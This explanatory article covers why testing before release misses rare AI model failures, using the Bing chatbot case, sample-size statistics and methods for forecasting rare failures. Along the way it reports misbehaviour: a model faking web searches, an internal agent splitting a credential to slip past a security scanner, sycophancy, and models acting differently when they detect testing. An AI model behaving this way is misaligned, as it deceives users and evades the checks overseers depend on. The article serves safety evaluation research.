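# AI model flaws that become visible only after broad deployment

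## Three kinds of flaw that testing before release can miss

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test new models before release. Some flaws appear only when very many people use a model, when people use it for hours at a time, or when they have used it for so long that it has changed how they think and act. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have put a good deal of work into finding such flaws sooner, though much of the published evidence consists of developers' reports on themselves.

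Deployment means putting a model to real use. It can be internal (the developer's staff only), limited (selected users) or broad (the general public). A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's behaviour before its release.

### The Bing chatbot, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft gave selected users a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The deployment was limited but large, with about a million testers within a few weeks. Some of them soon got alarming replies. The chatbot insulted an Associated Press reporter and compared him to Hitler, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that during a two-hour conversation the chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and urged him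 to leave his wife.

A little over a week after the announcement, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days of the preview. The company traced the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of which question it was answering and tended to pick up the user's tone. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using a search chatbot for general exploration and "social entertainment".

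On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, as OnMSFT reported in *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said in its announcement that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 10,000 of that length.

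The cap kept users away from the conditions under which the model went wrong, but it did not fix the model. It also prevented the long conversations that many users wanted. Five days later, in a follow-up titled *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft was already raising the cap to 6 turns a session and 60 a day.

### How a model reaches its users

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text by processing an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers adjust it in a second stage, post-training, which OpenAI outlined in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, the developer's system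 rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes the model's final behavior.

The developer chooses the examples and ratings used in training but doesn't write down the model's behaviour in advance, so it relies heavily on testing to find out what the training produced. Answers also depend on chance, because the model normally picks each fragment of text at random from the likely candidates. The same prompt (the text a user or tester types in) may produce a good answer ninety-nine times and a bad one the hundredth.

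OpenAI's account also describes the testing between training and release. Staff run the new version on fixed sets of prompts in mathematics, coding and conversation. They run safety tests, and experienced employees spend a lot of time talking to the model. For the most capable models, they also check whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and they bring in red teams, people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The last step is a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one.

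Only some of these checks could block a release. In May 2025, the safety tests that could do so dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases.

For major launches, OpenAI and other leading developers publish a system card, which describes the safety tests on a model and their results. Although the developer writes the card, it is often the best evidence outsiders have of what was checked before release.

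Release is seldom a single event. OpenAI put out five major updates to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, in about a year, and each one merged many small changes that staff had often tested separately. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) had already described safe deployment as a gradual process in which the developer widens access as evidence builds up. The paper argues that testing has to continue after release, partly because updates change the model and partly because nobody can fully anticipate what it will do once people are using it. Users find new applications and ways of prompting, and the model may work alongside other AI systems that its testers never saw.

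### Thousands of test runs, a billion users

It is easy to underestimate how small tests are compared with real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared one model's behaviour on a range of standard tests with its behaviour in production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles. The smallest test had 360 runs, a well-known public coding test had about 3,000, and the largest group of tests, which looks for signs of scheming, had about 10,000.

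ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The figure comes from OpenAI and counts people, each of whom may send dozens of messages.

If 1.2 billion users each sent just one message a week, which is a large underestimate, a fault that appears in one response in 100,000 would occur 12,000 times a week. A tester who ran 10,000 prompts would probably miss it. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and they expect that even a simulation of a million conversations would miss it. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, it would happen about 120 times a week.

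Tests differ from real use in content as well as size. Testers tend to choose difficult, hostile or invented prompts, which resemble a narrow slice of what people type. A model's failure rate on such prompts is therefore a poor guide to prevalence, the share of responses, conversations or users in which a given behaviour occurs. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, notes that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When it is present, a larger test of the same kind may only produce more examples of how the model behaves when tested.

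### Rare behaviours, long tasks and effects on users

It helps to sort the flaws that escape by where one would have to look to see them.

A rare behaviour is a fault that is fully contained in a single response but occurs in very few responses. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They found it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses in real use of a later model, GPT-5.4. A reader can recognise the fault from the response and the record of what the model did. Such responses are hard to find, however, and the chance of finding one depends on exposure, the amount of real or simulated use a model has had.

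Errors that arise in long tasks are different because a tester can read every step and still find nothing wrong. They mostly concern agents, models that act through tools over many steps with little human input in between. Testers need to judge the trajectory, the whole sequence of an agent's steps on one task. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model in internal use at OpenAI that got a login credential past a security scanner by splitting it in two and rejoining the pieces later. Tests made for short tasks tend to end before such behavior can begin. The Bing fault is of the same kind, or a similar one, since it emerged after many turns, although a person rather than a tool supplied each next step.

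Some effects on users show up only across a population, and there may be no faulty response to find. A chatbot can answer a lonely person kindly and sensibly every evening for a year, and that person may come to rely on it in place of friends. Such emotional over-reliance was among the concerns OpenAI raised in 2025. Transcripts can't show whether the chatbot caused it, since the person might have withdrawn from friends anyway. Finding out requires comparing many people who used the chatbot, or one version of it, with many who did not.

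Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Although gross flattery is visible in a single reply, a slight bias towards agreement may be visible only in its effects on a large number of people.

Sorting the flaws this way is useful because testers need to count responses for one kind, tasks for another and people for the third. A test of 10,000 short prompts produces 10,000 responses but includes no long tasks or users.

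### Why a flaw gets through

Where a flaw sits does not explain how the developer came to miss it, and the remedy depends on that explanation.

Sometimes the tests could not have shown the flaw because it was too rare for any test suite of practical size to catch, or because it appears only after the model has worked unsupervised for days or real people have used it for months. More tests of the same design would help very little. The developer has to estimate the risk indirectly, or release the model to a few users first, watch closely and keep the ability to reverse the release.

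Some flaws are missed because nobody tested for them, even though a suitable test would have caught them with modest effort. Either no one had thought to write the test, or the people who had were not part of the release process. The remedy is a new test, or a search broad enough to find faults that nobody has named yet. Calculator hacking, though rare, seems to be a flaw of this type. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search over simulated conversations with GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have exposed the behaviour before release. They reasonably call this evidence limited, since it covers a single behaviour, fairly common for a rare one, and OpenAI's staff were judging their own company's method. Tests based on past failures also tend to find only those kinds of failure. OpenAI wrote such tests after pausing its long-running model, and concedes that no fixed set of tests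 can anticipate every behaviour.

Sometimes testers saw a warning sign and others overruled them. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in the A/B test liked it. Better measurement may help a little by giving doubters a number to cite, but the main remedy is to change the rules on who can stop a release and on what grounds. OpenAI later promised to let judgements about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

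These explanations can be hard to tell apart from outside, as the Bing case shows. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". If he was right, the tests could not have shown the flaw, and a limited preview was the proper way to find it. Microsoft was milder in writing, saying that it would not typically find long and intricate conversations with internal testing. That could be true even if nobody had tried to test them, and an employee could have held a two-hour conversation with the chatbot. Critics cited by GBH said that more laboratory testing might have caught the problem.

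The warning may also have existed before the launch. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Microsoft had been testing a predecessor of the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, in India since late 2020. In November 2022 a user there posted strikingly similar abuse from it on Microsoft's support forum. Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was genuine. Even if it was, a support forum post is very different from a tester's objection that managers heard and set aside, and the report does not show that anyone with a say in the launch had read it.

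Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued for some leniency, telling NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every type of interaction may take so long that a competitor undercuts it. He still thought Microsoft's release was irresponsible. Judging from the public evidence, probably nobody looked for the flaw, because Microsoft expected people to search rather than chat for hours. "Impossible to discover" is the most comfortable explanation for a developer, since it implies that nobody made a mistake, so it should be checked each time it comes up. In principle, this is simple to do by testing the released model with the time and tools that the original testers had and seeing whether the flaw appears.

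## What a clean test result can and cannot rule out

Whether testers could have found a flaw before release depends partly on how often it causes failures and how many prompts they tried. Suppose they run a new model on 10,000 prompts and see no failures. The true failure rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that none of the 10,000 prompts triggered a failure. The number of tests limits how high the rate could plausibly be.

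### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails any one test. Assume that the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The model then passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

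Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Ten thousand clean tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day across 100 million daily conversations.

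Doctors have used the rule of three for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) asked fellow surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. A surgeon with 50 uneventful operations can exclude only complication rates above about 6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to public safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely cited test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 questions, and a clean run on it gives a bound of 1 in 701. Kaur wants developers to publish such bounds, which they can calculate from results they already have.

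The bound is a worst case, and treating it as an estimate can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the upper bound in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. For example, a developer that ranked possible flaws by their upper bounds would put the least-tested one first, however unlikely it was. It is better to start from everything known about the event, which for a language model could include how often earlier versions failed in the same way.

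### How far a clean run should change anyone's mind

Kaur disagrees with some critics' conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless, and the numbers support her for failures that are fairly common. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, compared with 59% for a model that fails on 1 in 1,000.

If an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 prompts without a failure should lower her probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower it only to about 44%. Showing that a new model fails less often than an old one is even harder. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

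Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent tests. If the failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even a clean run of that size would not shift the odds by a factor of two. The assumed limit seems too low for automated grading of ordinary conversations, since Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 alone. It may be about right for hostile prompts that people write and check by hand.

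### Once in 10 million conversations

Take the failure mentioned earlier, which happens once in every 10 million conversations. A team that runs a million independent tests sees it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a model fails in 1 of every 10 million conversations, a team that tests it on a million conversations has roughly a 90% chance of finding nothing. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, the failure happens about 10 times a day, and some user probably encounters it within a few hours. A million clean tests are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 3 in a million, or 300 failures a day.

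The same calculation for other rates gives:

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Chance of seeing it in 1 million tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Occurrences per day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
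| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10% | 30 million | 10 |

A team that cannot run 30 million tests has to extrapolate from how close the prompts it did run came to causing a failure. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* uses this approach.

The last column is the rate multiplied by the volume of use, so it is only as precise as the definition of "failure". *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore reports expected incidents under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer that quotes one number for expected failures should say which definition it used.

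### Seeing a behaviour often enough to recognise it

A reviewer may overlook one strange reply among hundreds of thousands, or take it for a fluke. Developers generally want to see a behaviour several times, say m times, before they call it a pattern.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, testers need to run enough tests that the expected number of sightings is about 3. The expected number rises to about 4.7 for at least two sightings, 9.2 for five and 15.7 for ten. Dividing it by the behaviour's rate gives the number of tests needed. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses, a 95% chance of at least one sighting takes about 300,000 tests, and the same chance of at least ten takes about 1.6 million.

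Williams and colleagues used this reasoning for GPT-5.4. They preregistered a hypothesis, meaning that they filed it before looking at the results, that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misbehaviour at or above a rate of about 0.003%. They derived this detection threshold, θ, from a sample of about 700,000 conversations. It is the smallest rate at which a behaviour would have at most a small chance, α/M, of appearing fewer than m times among N responses:

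Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≤ α/M, summing over k = 0 to m − 1

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of N, so each term is the probability of exactly k appearances. The researchers set m = 10 because they assumed they would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in their audit. They set α, the acceptable overall risk of missing something, at 5%. M, the largest number of new kinds of misbehaviour they allowed for, is also 10. They divided α by M because each new behaviour adds another chance to miss one. If each of ten behaviours has at most a 0.5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

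When N is 700,000, the threshold is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, which is the average the researchers need to be 99.5% sure of seeing it at least 10 times.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in the sample. The conversations dated from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, so the audit checked behaviour that had already reached users, but the same formula works for simulated conversations before a launch. The result gives limited assurance, because at 100 million responses a day, a new behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 2,800 times a day without contradicting the hypothesis. OpenAI already tracks one behaviour that is rarer than the threshold. In 2.2 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. If that behaviour had been new, it would have appeared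 about 15 times in the sample, so the audit would probably have caught it, but the preregistered claim would not have covered it.

The threshold depends mostly on the assumption that the audit notices any behaviour that appears 10 times. The evidence for this comes from calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool described earlier. At its GPT-5.4 rate, calculator hacking would appear about 250 times in such a sample, so it is weak evidence that the audit would notice a behaviour that appears only 10 times. If the audit recognised only half of all instances and still needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to about 1 in 17,500.

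The formula also treats the responses as independent draws from the traffic of interest. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the coding product Codex, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The threshold does not cover the excluded traffic.

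### The arithmetic of grader errors

Nobody can read a million responses, so developers use a grader, a model or rule that labels whether each response shows a given misbehaviour. When the misbehaviour is rare, even a grader with a small error rate can flag more false positives than real cases.

If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 responses, about 10 in a million will contain the behaviour. A grader that catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 good responses will produce about 1,000 false alarms. A developer who counted every flag as real would put the rate about a hundred times too high.

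Comparing models is also difficult. If the next model misbehaved twice as often, the number of flags would rise from about 1,010 to 1,020. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 30 in either direction, so the doubling would be undetectable.

People could read the 1,010 flagged responses and discard the false alarms, which is tedious but feasible. They could also pass the flagged responses to a second grader. If the two graders' mistakes were unrelated, the false alarms would fall from about 1,000 to about 1. But two language models are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

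Williams and colleagues' graders appear to raise far fewer than 1 false alarm per 1,000 responses. Their grader for unsafe help with self-harm flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so even if every flag was wrong, its false-alarm rate in that sample would be only about 1 in 27,000. The published rates don't show how many flags were correct or how many failures the graders missed. If a grader overlooks half of all failures, n clean tests count as only n/2, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 6/n.

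Kaur points out that a developer can also choose a stricter grader that flags borderline responses too. These are more common than serious failures, so a test of practical size can provide evidence about them. The developer still needs a further argument to connect that evidence to serious failures.

### When the tests are not independent

The calculations so far treat every test as an independent sample, but test sets are rarely built that way. Testers often write a few dozen prompts and then produce many variants of each. If a model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra variant adds less information than a new prompt would.

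Statisticians correct for similarity among test prompts with the design effect, 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of variants in each family and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 10,000 prompts come in families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 2,900. The upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run then rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate, though clustering always weakens a clean result.

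Failures can also cluster by language, topic or user group. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 50 replies in a language that accounts for 1% of traffic. Overall it occurs in 2 of every 10,000 replies, so a random sample of 10,000 conversations would miss it about 13% of the time. The general bound of 3 in 10,000 would still be correct as an average across all users. But only about 100 of the sampled conversations would be in that language, so a clean result would still be consistent with a 3% failure rate for its speakers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists handle this by applying the rule of three separately to each age group and sex.

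Prompts that testers invent give even less assurance, because they may leave out a whole group of users. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real questions to chatbots. By one measure of similarity, the test prompts were about three times as close to one another as to the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers type. Still, no number of clean results on one kind of prompt puts a limit on failures with another kind, unless there is reason to think the model responds to both in the same way.

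Chance also affects how the model answers each prompt. The elicitation probability is the chance that a particular prompt produces a given behaviour. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts once each and see 10 failures. The model might always fail on 10 of the prompts or fail 1% of the time on all 1,000, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that when testers gave a model the same prompts repeatedly, the estimated failure probability was close to zero with few samples per prompt and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number of repeats. The study concludes that single-sample tests systematically underestimate risk. That seems right for tests meant to find prompts that fail occasionally, but sampling one answer to each of many prompts still gives the correct failure rate on average.

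Repeating the same prompts adds answers without testing new prompts. The stress-testing study that used three definitions of failure drew 9,000 answers per model from only 90 prompts. If a model passed all 9,000, its failure rate on those 90 prompts would be below about 1 in 3,000. But 90 prompts are a small sample of everything people might type, so up to about 3% of all prompts could still cause failures.

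Published results sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of answers. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts with five answers each and, on Kaur's reading, reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. Users receive answers, so the share of harmful answers matters more to them than the share of prompts. Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful answers, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

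### The same limits in cars and medicines

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Their formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles the cars must drive without a failure, C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. With C at 95%, this is the equation behind the rule of three.

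American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate safety on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe in terms of deaths.

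Language model developers can run tests much faster than cars can cover miles, so they can feasibly test for failure rates of 1 in 100,000. Speed helps less with harms that build up in people over months, for which medicine is a closer comparison. The international guideline ICH E1 calls for 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total before a medicine for long-term use is approved, including at least 300 who have taken it for six months and 100 for a year. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* found that about 80% of new medicines for chronic use in the European Union met these minimums.

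If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect 1 patient in 500. If the reaction develops only after a year of treatment and only 100 of the patients were treated that long, it could still affect 3% of patients who take the treatment for a year.

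## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

Two prompts can both pass a test even though one is far more likely than the other to cause a failure. If a thousand test prompts include a few that come fairly close to causing a failure, a hundred thousand prompts of the same sort probably include some that come closer. Researchers have used this pattern to forecast failures, and have found more efficient ways to measure the small probabilities those forecasts depend on.

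### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, with co-authors at the Mila institute and the University of California, Berkeley, published a method for forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing. They begin with each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. They can estimate p by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can calculate p without sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in that sentence.

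Next, they convert each probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p always gives a higher ψ, and the conversion spreads out probabilities that otherwise sit bunched together near zero.

The researchers then discard all but the ten highest scores. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution, even if the ordinary draws look nothing like them. The researchers assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel family. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, this implies that for high scores

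log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. In a set of 1,000 test prompts, about 1 in 1,000 prompts scores as high as the top one, 2 in 1,000 score as high as the runner-up, and so on. That gives ten points, and the researchers fit a straight line through them by least squares.

To make a forecast, they extend the line. Let Q_ψ(n) be the score that only one prompt in n reaches. At that score S = 1/n, so

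log(1/n) = a·Q_ψ(n) + b

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the second formula with log n − b, which seems to be a sign error, since it doesn't follow from the first. Reversing the conversion turns the score back into a probability:

Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that among 1,000 test prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and 1 in 1,000 reaches 0.001. The two scores are −2.22 and −1.93, and a line through them has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. (The real method would fit ten points instead of two.) For n = 100,000, log n is 11.5, the score is −1.36, and the forecast elicitation probability is 0.02. This is easy to check by hand because each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, here 3/4. For n = 100, 1,000, 10,000 and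 100,000, the base-10 logarithms are −4, −3, −2.25 and −1.69, and the last is the logarithm of 0.02.

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would very probably have seen no failure. But the worst of 100,000 similar prompts is forecast to cause a failure 2% of the time. A user who sent that prompt 50 times would more likely than not get at least one harmful answer.

The same line gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which the paper calls the behaviour frequency. In the example, about 1 prompt in 6.6 million would cause the failure at least 10% of the time. The researchers also forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when users send n prompts once each:

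1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Researchers can estimate aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of many prompts causes a failure, by drawing the prompts' failure probabilities at random from test results for ordinary prompts and from a fitted line for extreme ones. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because many tiny probabilities add up.

### How close the forecasts came

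Nobody can check a forecast against billions of queries before release, so the researchers generated large sets of prompts, fitted the line to a small part of each set and checked the forecast against the rest. For misuse, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. They fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. In most of these tests, the failure was a specific harmful sentence or a keyword within it, because the probability of either takes little compute to calculate.

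The log-normal baseline, included for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all of the scores and calculates the expected maximum of n draws. Its forecasts for extreme prompts therefore depend on how typical prompts behave. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
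|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse (fitted on 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, overstates how far off most forecasts were. For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these large misses probably involve probabilities too small to matter, since the paper's plots go down to 10⁻⁴⁰ and the average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was less than 0.02.

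Larger test sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal baseline. Going from 100 test prompts to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal. Anthropic's announcement reported that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, a figure from the case in which the researchers fitted on 900 prompts and forecast for 90,000. Underestimates matter because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, and the log-normal did so 72% of the time.

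A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured something closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled 100 answers, and sometimes 500, to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. On average, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test set gave an error of about a factor of three. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. The keyword count is a rough measure, since an answer can contain the keyword without being useful, or be useful without it.

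The remaining tests covered ordinary use by businesses, which give a model standing instructions in a system prompt. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On average, forecasts differed from the actual probability by 0.05 with the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 with the baseline. But a developer needs a forecast only when no system prompt in the test set has already pushed the model towards the bad answer. On those questions both methods did worse and the gap between them narrowed, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

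None of these forecasts went beyond 1,000 times the size of the test set. The researchers believe that extending them to billions of queries needs "only slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and in a separate experiment their forecasts were slightly too high, with the overestimate growing as they extrapolated further.

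That experiment tested whether the forecasts could help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on a cheap model that writes many attack prompts or a more expensive one that writes fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

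### Making rare answers common, then correcting for it

The forecasts start from elicitation probabilities, the chances that particular prompts produce a harmful answer. When these probabilities are small and harmful answers can take many forms, a tester needs to sample many answers to measure them. Importance sampling, a long-established statistical technique, can greatly reduce that number.

The tester samples answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, then gives each answer a weight to correct for the alteration. Let T(x) be the probability that the target model writes answer x, A(x) the probability that the altered model does, and h(x) equal 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. After sampling k answers from the altered model, the estimate is

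(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · T(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ)

Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model half the time. Of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 500 are harmful. If each of these is 5,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the target, it gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the target model's true rate. A tester who took 1,000 answers from the target model would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

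The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every answer that the target can, but it may still be inaccurate in practice. If the altered model seldom gives some kind of harmful answer that the target gives relatively often, most samples will include no answers of that kind, and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally a sample will include one with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high.

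In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to a deliberately simple problem, estimating how often a small language model writes one particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always wrote the most likely next token, so only the prompts were random. Each prompt was a string of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to measure how often the models wrote each token, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect the chosen token to appear under plain sampling.

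Two importance sampling methods favoured prompts that raised the model's score for the target token, then weighted the results to correct for that bias. Both beat plain sampling and activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and uses its tail to estimate how likely a rare output is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remains interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one example of the behaviour. ARC gives the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that leads to a given output is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy because a hash behaves like a random number.

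The methods Wu and Hilton compared often returned an estimate of zero, for which the error measure was undefined, so they adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The setting was also far from real failures because, as ARC acknowledged, anyone worried about one specific token could block it with a filter.

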